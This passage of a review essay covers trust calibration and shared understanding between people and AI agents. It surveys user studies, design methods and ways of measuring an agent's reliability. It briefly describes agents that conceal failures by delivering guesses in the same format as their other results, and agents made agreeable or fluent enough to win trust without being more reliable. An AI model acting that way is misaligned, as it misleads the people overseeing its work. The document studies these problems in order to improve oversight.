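The eight participants with the most experience and confidence in data science were classed as experts. They scored 51% on average for understanding their own work, compared with 22% for the ten novices who could be scored. The experts explored the data first, broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's choices more often than the novices did. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them passed the work to three further agents and ran out of time before he could read the result.

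The seven participants who understood their work best had completed 30% of the task on average, while the other 11 who could be scored had completed 76%. The time limit probably worsened this trade-off between understanding and progress, because job applicants had been given several days. In an office, people might finish first and study the result later, if they have time before the next task.

Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid. The experts also tended to trust AI more, and only one of the eight was sceptical, so the study can't show how sceptical experts behave.

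People's descriptions of how they delegate were also unreliable, especially among novices. Ma and colleagues used a scale from 1, where the agent works alone, to 5, where the person is fully involved. Novices rated themselves about one point higher than the researchers did after watching them, and none rated themselves lower than the researchers did. Experts' ratings were close to the researchers' on average. Part of the gap may come from the question, which asked about people's usual work rather than this unfamiliar task. Even so, when a manager asks staff how closely they supervise their agents, those who know least about the work may overstate their involvement the most.

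Ma and colleagues present all of this as a source of hypotheses. They studied a small group from one company, with one task and one agent, and relied on participants' ratings of their own expertise.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a far larger group of about 235,000 people, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session, rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale, and listed the decisions made. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. This may help explain why users reject so many plans and so few single actions, since plans contain the decisions they want to make themselves.

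The table compares sessions from the same month on similar work of similar value. "Verified success" means Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Users rated as novices | Users rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
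| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the scale, so a clerk may not need to be an outstanding accountant to direct an invoice agent well. Her profession may matter even less, since people outside software jobs reached verified success in 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for people in software jobs.

Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, a weakness that a larger sample can't fix. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a user may look less expert than she is when a session goes badly. The measure of success also relies on what appears in the transcript. A session could easily count as a verified success if a satisfied user saved a model with the hidden fault from Ma and colleagues' task.

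The two studies seem to disagree about how experts work. Ma and colleagues' experts stayed closely involved, while in Anthropic's sessions one message from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, and one from a novice only about five. Much of that gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic allowed for the kind of task, its value and several other factors, each step up the scale added about 9%, or about 41% from bottom to top. Experts may also adjust to the situation. One of the data scientists whom Ma and colleagues observed said that in his daily work he reads only the agent's summaries, but that he starts more manually when the data are new to him. For somebody who works with the same agent for years, a job that has become routine is therefore the likeliest place for close supervision to lapse. (Long use may also weaken the skills that supervision requires.)

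### How people picture several agents

Some people now direct several agents at once, so they need an idea of how the agents interact. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), Naik, Toombs and colleagues interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with multi-agent systems. Each interview lasted up to an hour and included a walkthrough of a tool the participant used.

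Participants compared the agents to a team of experts, the trades on a building site, a business with a front and a back office, and a personal shopper who consults specialists in different shops. Three of these four comparisons came from the same person, so they don't show that such comparisons were common. Others described the agents as software components, each with one narrow job.

Each picture encourages expectations that may be false. A good electrician who finds that the plumber has drilled through a cable will say so, but an agent may build on another agent's mistake. Participants had seen agents pass errors on to other agents and get stuck in unproductive loops. In the office comparison, the user deals only with the front office, but such errors can start in the back office, where she doesn't see them. A software component normally gives the same output for the same input, but agents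 built on language models often don't.

Naik and colleagues didn't measure how accurate these mental models were. They also interviewed each person only once, so their study can't show whether people abandon a comparison when an agent stops fitting it.

### Three teams over several months

Lindley and colleagues followed people for longer. They studied two teams and their own working environment, in which people and agents share a store of files.

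| Setting | People | Period in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientific team working with biological data | Four participants | March to June | Two group interviews, four individual interviews, five observed working sessions and some chat transcripts |
| A machine-learning research team | Seven participants | February to June | A workshop, seven interviews and a follow-up survey |
| "The Assembly" | The researchers themselves | March to October | Their own reflections and notes, meeting transcripts and stored files |

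The researchers say that these cases shaped their ideas and can't confirm them. The groups were small, and the researchers may have been too familiar with their own environment to see it clearly. Using AI in the analysis may also have influenced the themes they found. All three settings involved office and research work with software agents, so the findings may not apply to other kinds of work, team sizes or agents. Interviews and work records show how people coordinated but don't directly measure anyone's mental model.

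The scientific team kept slides, notes, definitions and earlier work in a shared store that people and agents could use. Before the agent wrote any analysis code, it asked the team structured questions, one at a time. Colleagues often gathered around the screen to answer them together. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question.

The group might not have asked that question themselves, because people rarely ask about things they assume they agree on. An agent that works through every choice in turn will raise those things too. The scientists had made questions part of their procedure, whereas people and GPT-4.1 asked each other for little clarification in the puzzle experiment described earlier.

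After such a session, team members felt they had a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood. But some of the disagreements and side decisions that had brought the group together never entered the instructions or the stored files, so the agent had a record of the chosen approach but not of the team's reasons for it. The same happened when one specialist handed an agent's analysis to another. The files often showed what the agent had done, but not the reasons a colleague needed to continue the work.

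The machine-learning team relied on meetings, setting goals every quarter and holding a review after each two-week work period. Between meetings, members sometimes thought they were pursuing the same objective when they had subtly different ideas of its priorities or of what would count as success. Because nobody openly disagreed, these differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting. Members said agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

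In the Assembly, the researchers wrote their goals in files, which agents consulted before other material. The researchers' thinking kept developing in meetings and as they worked on drafts, but they often didn't update the goal files. Some files became outdated, and some goals existed in several versions. The shared store also held transcripts of 186 meetings, so an agent still following an old goal could have access to evidence that it had changed. Conversations between one researcher and an agent didn't enter the store.

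Lindley and colleagues describe what they saw as a cycle with four stages:

- People and agents build enough shared understanding to begin.
- They act on it.
- Their interpretations drift apart as the work changes.
- They rebuild an understanding that is good enough for the next step.

The group's preparations for one of its own meetings show how this can happen. The team agreed that the meeting was to demonstrate its technology and explore a collaboration, and recorded this in a goal file. One agent helped turn the goal into an outline, and another turned the outline into a presentation. Each file was current when the agent used it. But people could then edit the presentation until it no longer followed the outline, and after the meeting, both the goal and the outline were likely to be out of date. An agent that reused them to prepare for a different audience would be working from an outdated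 purpose.

Not all drift needs repair, since colleagues need compatible expectations, not identical ones. Lindley et al. are most concerned about what they call consequential moments, when somebody is about to act on a goal or plan that may no longer hold, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Examples include handing a task to a colleague and returning to a task after a break.

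They haven't yet tested the cycle on a new team, and its stages can overlap. The cycle also deals mainly with interpretations that diverge. A meeting can reconcile those, but it won't correct a mistake that everyone shares, like the one the clerk and her agent made about the supplier's currency.

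## Design methods for keeping trust and understanding accurate

The teams that Lindley and colleagues followed mostly repaired their misunderstandings in meetings, after the work had progressed. Designers can also try to prevent misunderstandings by changing what the agent shows, what it stores, how it talks about its mistakes, or how much of the work people keep doing themselves. There are many such proposals but few trials, and hardly any of the trials last longer than a single session.

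### Designing for interdependence

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement between people who work together. Each party intends to work towards the shared goals, will correct mistaken assumptions, and will tell the others before dropping out. Drivers have such an agreement about the rules of the road. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that they can no longer predict what he will do.

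Several of the ten challenges concern machines that compensate for a problem without alerting anyone until they no longer can. An aircraft's automation can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing, then reach its limit and hand over a plane that is already hard to control. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late. An invoice agent can also hide a problem if it fails five times to read a damaged scan, guesses on the sixth attempt, and delivers the guess in the same format as its other results.

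The article reports no experiment. It argued that no automation that existed or was expected at the time could fully enter into a compact as people do. Language models can now produce all the right phrases, including "I'm having trouble with this one". But the compact also requires the agent to say this whenever it is having trouble and only then, which is much harder.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already asked designers to let users see what a machine is doing and redirect it easily. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turn these ideas into a procedure with three requirements, which apply to people and machines alike:

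- Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of a member's status and of what it knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that others can rely on a member's actions when they plan their own.
- Directability means that others can influence what a member does, by a command or by something milder, such as a warning.

The designer breaks the task into steps and lists what each step demands. She rates how well each team member could do the step alone and how much the others could help. Help can be essential, as when a robot can't lift a load by itself, or optional, as when someone tells a colleague that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle optional help.

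They used the procedure in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a remote operator guided a simulated humanoid robot through tasks such as picking up a hose. Signals took at least half a second to travel between operator and robot.

| Step | Robot alone | Operator's possible help | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot | Can recognise it easily on video | Let the operator place a virtual hose in a 3D model that the robot uses |
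| Walk to it | Can | Almost none with footsteps, because of the delay | Put great effort into making the walking reliable |
| Position the hand | Can, but not reliably | Can do it, but not reliably either | Let either of them do it, with a virtual arm that turns red if a position is impossible |
| Check the grasp | Cannot | Can, from a suitable angle | Add a movable view, because the hand hides the hose from the robot's camera |

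The table also showed why a scripted grasp often failed. The team had recorded a successful grasp as a script so that the robot could repeat it automatically, but the robot couldn't check the grasp itself, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The designers then made the robot show each action and pause before taking it. A bad step still meant abandoning the script, so they also let the operator change, repeat or skip steps.

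The team used 50 scripts in the competition's five hose runs. Half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight failures. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm and the other 1% through older joint-by-joint controls. Three of the five runs would have failed without the older controls, so removing them to simplify the screen would have been a mistake.

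Johnson and colleagues' team came first of 26 qualifying teams, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging, but the team may also have had better engineers or a better walking algorithm, and nobody tested the same team without the method. The operator also averaged nine pauses and seven corrections in a run of at most 30 minutes, and no clerk could supervise an invoice agent that closely all year.

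The competition allowed each team at most seven and a half hours of operation, so it couldn't show what happens to such a table over time. Johnson and colleagues say the table has to change along with the design. In the clerk's office, the row for tax codes would have correctly read "agent: can" until an update removed the tax tool. If nobody then revised the row, the table would still look authoritative while causing the misunderstanding it was meant to prevent.

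### Storing who knows what, and why

Some designs give the agent an explicit model of its team, which records each member's goals, beliefs, role, abilities and current activity. Rules update the model when something happens. For example, if a clerk opens a warning, one rule records that she knows about it, and if she goes on leave, another transfers her approvals to her deputy.

An agent may have a sound model of the task but no model of the person it works with. One remedy is for the agent to record what the person believes, using rules that infer beliefs from behaviour. Such an agent can register that a serious warning has been unopened since Tuesday and send it again by another route. But the rules can be wrong, because people sometimes open messages without taking them in. Klein and colleagues observed an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a shared display. The brigade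 commander telephoned a staff officer anyway, because he couldn't tell whether the officer had noticed it. An agent needs similar confirmation before it records that a person knows something.

The records also go out of date at different speeds. If changes of a certain kind come at random, once every T months on average, the chance that an entry is wrong t months after the last check is

1 − e^(−t/T)

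Suppose approval roles in the clerk's office change once a year on average and the payment procedure once every five years. Three months after a check, the entry on roles has a 22% chance of being wrong and the entry on procedure about 5%. To keep both risks at 5%, the agent would have to ask about roles about every 19 days, but about the procedure only every three months. Asking about both on the same schedule either wastes the clerk's time or leaves the entry on roles unreliable.

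Someone has to write the rules and decide what the records cover, and the agent can't track kinds of facts that they leave out. Andrews and colleagues' 2022 review found no measured benefit to mixed teams' performance.

Work that goes on for months requires more than facts about the present. Denno, Kim and Lelouche write in *Challenges of Trustworthy Human/AI Teaming in Long-running Relationships* that it requires "remembering what you committed to and why". In their example, factory production scheduling, an AI agent interviews the staff about how they make their product and gradually writes the scheduling problem in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints that a computer program then solves. The work is part of a project at NIST, the US standards agency, intended to help smaller manufacturers use complex tools. NIST describes the project in *Human/Machine Teaming for Manufacturing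 Digital Twins*.

The reason for a commitment matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a furniture factory paints on Thursdays because its largest customer collects on Fridays, and in spring the customer switches to Mondays. If the agent has stored only "paint on Thursdays", it will keep scheduling around a Friday collection that no longer happens. If it has also stored the reason, it can recognize that the new collection day affects the rule and ask whether the rule still applies. Similarly, the clerk's instruction in May to hold a supplier's invoices needed the condition "until the dispute is settled".

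Denno and colleagues build several safeguards into an agent that interviews factory staff to produce a schedule. A planning program that encodes an expert interviewer's knowledge chooses each question based on earlier answers. The system turns the conversation into diagrams and other intermediate models that people can inspect, so they don't have to take the finished schedule on faith. In a hidden second conversation, a language model plays an expert on the product, and the agent uses its answers to avoid asking the staff about what is true of nearly every such factory. When a person's answer conflicts with the intermediate models built so far, the agent asks for clarification.

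The hidden expert saves time but can let errors into the model unnoticed. If this factory does something unusual and the agent skips the question about it, the standard answer goes into the model, and nobody disagrees because nobody was asked. Someone who knows the factory may catch the error by reading the intermediate diagrams.

In *Cognitive Work in Future Manufacturing Systems*, Denno (2024) treats the formulation as something to refine methodically as the work proceeds, a process he calls "flexecution". This makes the history of a schedule valuable. In *Human+AI Teaming Standards Roadmapping Panel*, a set of slides for a discussion of standards, he asks what such a history would have to contain before people could trust the team's decisions. He mentions model revisions, rejected hypotheses and occasions when an operator overruled the machine, but leaves the question open. A complete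 history could easily be too long for people to read in full.

So far, the team has tested its interviewer on simulated experts, with products taken from a television series about how everyday things are made, which has about 1,600 varied segments. Simulated experts don't forget why they agreed to something months earlier, so the team hasn't yet tested the part of the problem that lasts for months. The slides list tests with students as a future step.

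### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations are meant to help people tell good output from bad, but *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that they don't do this reliably and can make people rely on a system too much or too little. One likely reason is that an agent can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, explanations supported trust about as much when the robot's new route turned out badly as when it turned out well.

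Explaining only an AI's confident predictions may work better than explaining all of them. *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, by Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues which showed that this could reduce overtrust. Presumably, people check a prediction more carefully when it comes without an explanation.

An agent can also display its confidence as a number. Parakh and colleagues review studies of this method, some of which found that it improved trust or performance, while others found mixed or inconclusive effects. They suggest that a low number should make a person less willing to accept that suggestion but may make her trust the agent more overall, because it shows that the agent recognises its limits. A study that measures only one of these kinds of trust could miss the effect on the other.

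A good display can save the clerk weeks of learning where her agent makes mistakes. The agent gets 95% of domestic invoices right and 60% of foreign ones. If it marks its 80 domestic codings "95%" and its 20 foreign ones "60%", she can read only the 20 and find eight of the week's twelve errors on her first day. But if the domestic suppliers change their invoice forms and the agent's accuracy on them falls to 85% while the label stays at "95%", she will miss twelve domestic errors a week instead of four. The outdated label also gives her less reason to suspect a problem than a colleague who never had a display.

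Using a confidence display can make it less accurate. Parakh and colleagues trained their agents for a military strategy game without human partners. When a person overrules an agent, the game may enter situations that never came up in training, where the agent's confidence scores may mean little. Over a long partnership, people overrule agents many times, and each time can affect what comes next. Parakh and colleagues designed an experiment with two practice rounds and six test rounds, using scores chosen for their accuracy. It would show how people use accurate confidence scores for about an hour. Studying what happens when the scores get worse would require a different experiment.

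### Apologies, warnings and agreements

After a failure, an agent can try to repair trust. Chen and colleagues report that people usually keep relying on a capable partner who sometimes makes mistakes, but quickly stop if they infer deception or bad intentions. Denial and blame-shifting, which de Visser and colleagues list among the possible repair methods, are therefore poor choices in a long relationship, because people have plenty of time to discover the truth.

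The RescueBot experiment can't show how much an apology helps, because everyone received one. Over months, the content of an apology probably matters more than its tone. If the agent tells the clerk that it misread a currency symbol, lists the other invoices with the same symbol and records a rule for the future, she has something to check. But an agent built on a language model can promise to be more careful without any change to its memory or settings, and it may then make the same mistake in the next session.

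Designers can also lower expectations by warning people before a failure. The Beta model suggests that the effect of a general warning fades quickly. For example, one clerk might start with α at 9 and β at 1, so that she expects the agent to be right 90% of the time, while a colleague who has heard a warning starts at 6 and 4 and expects 60%. The agent then gets 80 of 100 invoices right. If every result counts equally, their estimates become 81% and 78%, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to less than three. Chen and colleagues likewise report that in long studies of teams, early impressions quickly gave way to experience.

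A specific warning should stay useful for longer. If the warning is "weak on faint scans," the clerk knows which invoices to read, and the warning applies until the weakness disappears. A similarly specific description helped Narayanan and Feigh's participants, though they used it for only 12 tasks.

Work agreements put expectations in writing. Klein and colleagues observe that skilled teams become predictable through long experience together, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover make up for the lack of it with explicit procedures. A team whose agent may change several times a year is more like the bureaucracy. An agreement can also stay in use after the people who made it leave, so their successors don't have to start from nothing.

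Software can enforce only some of the clauses in an agreement. Klein and colleagues describe policies that restrict a machine's actions without needing its cooperation, and that people can change while it runs. The office can block any payment above 10,000 until the finance director approves it, and the block works even if the agent no longer has the instruction because a summary left it out. Software can't enforce "Tell the clerk when you are unsure" in the same way, because the agent has to notice that it is unsure. An office that writes both clauses into one document may come to expect them to be equally reliable. Nobody seems to have measured how much such agreements improve the match between trust and trustworthiness, in one session or over many.

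### Keeping people able to judge

All these methods assume a person who can still tell good work from bad. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that current ways of building and using agents erode this ability. They start from an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able she is to take over when it fails. Supervising an agent requires attention, knowledge of the task and awareness of the situation. People who use agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt and compare, so they get worse at what supervision requires.

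Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads well, training can reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful reading even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk.

The evidence for the separate steps varies in strength. The paper cites research on the loss of skills and on people accepting wrong answers, but also programmers' own accounts of finding the work stultifying. It also cites early results showing weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which don't show that somebody will supervise an invoice agent badly a year later. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent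 takes actions that the person has to authorise while they are under way. It adds that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This second reply seems stronger, since a clerk can hardly adapt to an agent that is different every few months.

One remedy is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they have to think for themselves. A person may have to record her own answer before seeing the agent's, choose whether to see the agent's answer at all, or reply to a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These methods target overtrust, particularly the tendency to settle on an answer because it came first. Mitchell and colleagues draw here on 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues, and on early evidence that people may like systems that reduce overreliance less. This matters over a long period because people who tolerate an annoying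 tool for an afternoon may switch it off within a month.

Repetition may weaken the remedy too. In Anthropic's test, people who had already answered many requests were less likely to refuse the dangerous command. A question about assumptions is another request, so by the fortieth time the clerk may give a stock reply.

If coding an invoice by hand takes the clerk three minutes, coding all 100 before seeing the agent's answers takes five hours a week and makes the agent nearly pointless. Coding ten at random takes half an hour and also keeps her in practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of practice too, through regular spells of doing the work without AI. But on average only two of the ten invoices will be foreign, so she would do better to practise mostly on foreign ones, where her judgement matters most.

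They give no figure for how much practice is enough. The right amount probably depends on whether a worker once had the skill or never learned it. A clerk who coded invoices for ten years before the agent arrived may need only a reminder, while her successor, who has never worked without an agent, needs training. Other measures change the job rather than the interface. These include breaks, rotation between tasks, and a rule that whoever checks the agent's work shouldn't gain from its approval.

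### Fewer, larger decisions

It may be better to ask people to make fewer decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and lists batch review among the methods. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that effective oversight can cost so much that it undermines the point of having an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also support batch review, so the disagreement is mainly about whether choosing decisions better would be enough without practice, breaks and the other measures.

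In an hour, the clerk can review 240 requests one at a time, at 15 seconds each, or the same 240 actions in twelve batches of 20, at five minutes each. Batches let her notice problems that don't show in any single request. For example, two payments of 4,800 to the same supplier may each look fine, and she would suspect a duplicate only if she saw them together. Anthropic's users also rejected plans far more often than single actions, though a plan gives them more to disagree with.

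However, a batch arrives after the agent has done the work, so the agent needs to stop for review before any action that can't be undone. At the 0.8% rate Anthropic found, the clerk would face about two such stops among her 240 actions. An agent may also depart from its plan, but experienced developers treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

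*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also proposes relaxing approvals as an agent demonstrates its reliability. This is sensible for a stable agent. When the supplier replaces the model, though, only the old model has been shown to be reliable, so the office should bring back some approvals until the new one has demonstrated its own reliability. The office also needs to keep checking a few items after it relaxes approvals, or it will have no evidence that could lead it to tighten them.

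### Where the aims conflict

Everything that makes an agent easier to understand takes up attention. If the clerk's agent explained each of its 100 codings in a note that took 30 seconds to read, she would spend 50 minutes a week reading notes, mostly about invoices it had coded correctly. Klein and colleagues list limiting such demands as their tenth challenge, and Johnson and colleagues warn designers against maximising observability, predictability or directability. They recommend just enough of each to support the specific ways team members help each other. The right amount will change as the clerk learns. She may want the reasons for every foreign coding in her first week, but only for unusual ones in her second year.

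Adaptation conflicts with predictability. Klein and colleagues point out that the more a machine adjusts to its operator, the more reluctant she may become to adjust to it, because its changes confuse her. Suppose the agent learns that the clerk always accepts its doubtful codings below 50 euros and stops marking them as doubtful. The agent has adapted to her correctly, but she has learned to treat unmarked codings as safe, and they no longer always are. The agent could announce such changes and let her refuse them, though this would mean more messages. It could also save up its changes and make them once a quarter, which would keep its behavior stable for three months at a time but make it slower to adapt to what she wants. Developers can similarly limit the harm of updates by keeping new versions compatible with old ones.

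The hardest conflict is between being pleasant and being accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that people prefer and trust models that agree with them more than a human would, and that they take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Making an agent more agreeable or fluent can therefore raise trust without making the agent more reliable. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training, in which developers often ask people to compare single replies. They prefer to judge a whole sequence of work by what the person and the agent achieve together.

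The two standards can favour different agents. Suppose one agent asks the clerk about ten invoices a week, taking a minute each time, while another guesses. If half of the questions prevent an error that would take 20 minutes to fix, ten minutes of interruptions save her 100 minutes of corrections. But she rates the agent at the end of each conversation, after the interruptions and before the errors have surfaced, so the agent that guesses gets the higher rating. Chen and colleagues offer their alternative as a research programme, drawn partly from a 2025 workshop with 70 participants. Developers who adopt it will have to wait until errors have surfaced and been fixed before they can score a conversation.

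## Checking trust and shared understanding while the team is working

A team with good displays, written agreements and regular practice can still misjudge its agent after an update. While the team is working, an office therefore has to check whether people's trust matches how reliable the agent is on its current mix of tasks, and whether members' expectations of each other agree and are correct. Questionnaires and similarity scores provide part of the evidence, but they record what people think, so somebody still has to compare that with the facts.

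Good results don't prove that a team has a shared understanding either. In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023), people made map-based decisions with an AI that either had or lacked a model of how they worked. When it lacked one, people took about eight seconds longer and looked up more information, but their scores didn't fall significantly. They had made up for the missing model with extra work, which a manager who watched only the scores would not have noticed.

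### How many tasks it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose an agent pays suppliers, and the office wants to know that it pays the wrong one less than once in 1,000 tasks. If the agent fails at a rate p, and one task doesn't affect the next, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The office can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once that chance has dropped to 5%:

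(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 tasks. At 50 tasks a day, weekends included, that takes 60 days.

An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks, ten times better than the office requires, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tasks. If the office decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 4,740 tasks, or 95 days.

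The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. The people checking payments might catch only one failure in 20, which is about how often the most practised testers refused Anthropic's dangerous command. The office would then need about 60,000 tasks without a reported failure to reach the same confidence, which would take more than three years.

The result also depends on the mix of tasks. If a fifth of the payments are foreign, the 2,995 tasks include about 600 foreign ones, enough to show only that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 200 of those wrong. To show that it gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 foreign payments wrong, the office would have to wait 300 days. If the company takes on many foreign suppliers in the meantime, the result for the old mix no longer applies to the current work.

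Common errors are easier to measure than rare ones, but measuring them still takes time. The clerk's agent codes about 60% of foreign invoices correctly. To estimate this rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the clerk needs the correct codes for about 370 foreign invoices. At 20 a week, this takes more than four months.

This gives the office only the agent's side of the comparison. It must also find out what people expect, and they may not think in numbers. Walsh and Feigh found that people tended to sort an AI's accuracy into a few coarse categories, although it varied along a scale. Someone who considers the agent "good" may have no opinion on whether it fails once in 200 tasks or once in 1,000. A concrete question is probably better, such as whether she would be surprised if the agent got one of the next 200 foreign payments wrong.

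### When old evidence still counts

If the supplier replaces the agent every six weeks, each version completes 2,100 tasks before the count restarts. A perfect record over those tasks shows that failures are rarer than about 1 in 700, but the office learns this only on the day that version leaves. On the first morning with a new version, the clerk may trust it as much as she trusted the last one, even though the office has no live evidence about it yet.

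Some evidence still applies after the agent changes version. The software block on payments above 10,000 doesn't depend on the agent, so its full record still applies as long as nobody has changed the block. The record of the agent's judgement about which supplier to pay may not, because that judgement depends on the model.

The office can also replay old cases, as it would to measure an update's compatibility. It could run the new version on 3,000 saved payments, without letting it send money, and have the results within a day. The short time doesn't matter because the formula counts tasks, not days. But the saved cases represent last quarter's suppliers, and the replay tests only the agent, since it can't show how the clerk will respond to the new version's notes.

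The office could also give old tasks partial credit. If it counts each of the last version's 2,100 tasks as half a task, it starts with 1,050 and needs 1,945 more. That takes 39 days, just within the six weeks. If it counts each as a tenth, it needs 56 days and never finishes. The credit is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, so it should depend on what changed. After an update to how the agent reads currency symbols, old tasks involving foreign payments may deserve no credit, and those involving domestic payments nearly full credit. A series of harmless updates is a reason to give more credit after the next one, but it is weak evidence if the supplier has never made that kind of change before.

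An agent can also get worse without any announced update. If its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000, the first failure at the new rate will come after about 1,000 more tasks on average, or 20 days' work. Counting failures is therefore a slow way to detect the change. People's mistaken expectations of the agent may show up sooner, because they act on them before anything goes wrong.

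### Inferring beliefs from actions

*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for detecting mismatched mental models during surgery by inferring team members' beliefs from their actions. For each member, a program starts with a prior probability for each belief the member might hold and multiplies it by the probability of each of the member's actions under that belief. It then picks the most probable belief for each member and reports a mismatch if those beliefs differ.

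In an invented example, an update has removed an invoice agent's tax tool, and the agent's new instructions leave tax codes to the clerk. She opens the tax field on 10% of invoices if she thinks the agent still checks the codes, and on 70% if she knows that this is now her job. A program that estimates which belief she holds starts by treating the two as equally likely.

| Invoice | What the clerk does | Chance if she thinks the agent checks | Chance if she knows it is her job | Probability that she thinks the agent checks |
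|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| 1 | Leaves the field closed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 2 | Leaves it closed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 3 | Leaves it closed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 96% |
| 4 | Opens it | 0.1 | 0.7 | 79% |

After the first invoice, for example, the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The agent's actions show that it leaves tax codes to her, so the program could report a mismatch after three invoices, long before a tax inspector would find it.

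The answer depends heavily on how often the program assumes the clerk opens the field. If she is so busy this week that she opens it on only 20% of invoices, even though she knows it is her job, three closed fields raise the probability to just 59%. A program that still assumes 70% will report 96%.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks from heart surgery. In one, a trainee anaesthetist has to give protamine, a drug that reverses a blood thinner, in small doses. Some trainees wrongly think they should give it all at once, which can be life-threatening. The trainee had this wrong idea in 155 of the 300 runs the researchers generated. The program identified 119 of those 155 runs (76.8%) using only what happened up to the surgeon's request for the drug, before any harm was possible.

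The program judged 66.3% of the 300 runs correctly. These figures imply about 65 false alarms among the 145 trainees who had understood correctly. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake, which is reasonable when half the trainees are mistaken. Mismatches are presumably much rarer in real surgery. If one trainee in 100 were mistaken and the program performed equally well, only about one alarm in 59 would be genuine, and surgeons would soon learn to ignore it.

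In the other task, one nurse asks another to fetch either sutures or a scalpel, and the program can detect the request but not which item was requested. It caught 75.9% of mismatches when given seven steps of activity and 98.5% when given whole runs of about 30 steps. By the end of a run, though, the team can usually see for itself that the wrong item has arrived.

The data came from the same assumptions that the program used to interpret them. For instance, the researchers built the simulation so that trainees who communicate more are less likely to be mistaken. The program had the correct rules for how each member would act under each belief, and a record of every action. Beliefs also stayed fixed during a task. None of this holds over months. The clerk's habits change as she learns, and she does part of her checking in her head or over the phone. The method also compares members only with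 each other, so it can't detect a mistake that she and the agent share.

*Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (2023) removes one of these assumptions. Its program learns how members behave from records of past tasks, so nobody has to specify their habits by hand. It then estimates their mental states during a new task and intervenes when the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. But somebody still has to label the mental states in some of the records, and records made with the previous version of an agent may lead to wrong estimates about the current one.

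Some evidence from real people suggests that behaviour reveals how a person makes decisions. Walsh and Feigh sorted people's decisions into those that used shortcuts and those that weighed the options more analytically. A program that saw only the behaviour misclassified 7.8% of cases on a map of Chicago and 19.1% on a map of Houston. The categories came from an analysis of behaviour and accuracy, so these error rates measure how well the program's inferences matched those from that analysis. A person's general approach is also easier to infer than a particular false belief, because every decision she makes is evidence of her approach.

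### Finding disagreements in conversation

People also reveal their beliefs in what they say to each other. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, used a language model to look for four kinds of discrepancy in conversations between teammates:

- a contradiction, where one member believes something and the other believes the opposite;
- an omission, where one member lacks something the other knows;
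- a false belief, which conflicts with established facts;
- an unsupported belief, which nothing available confirms or refutes.

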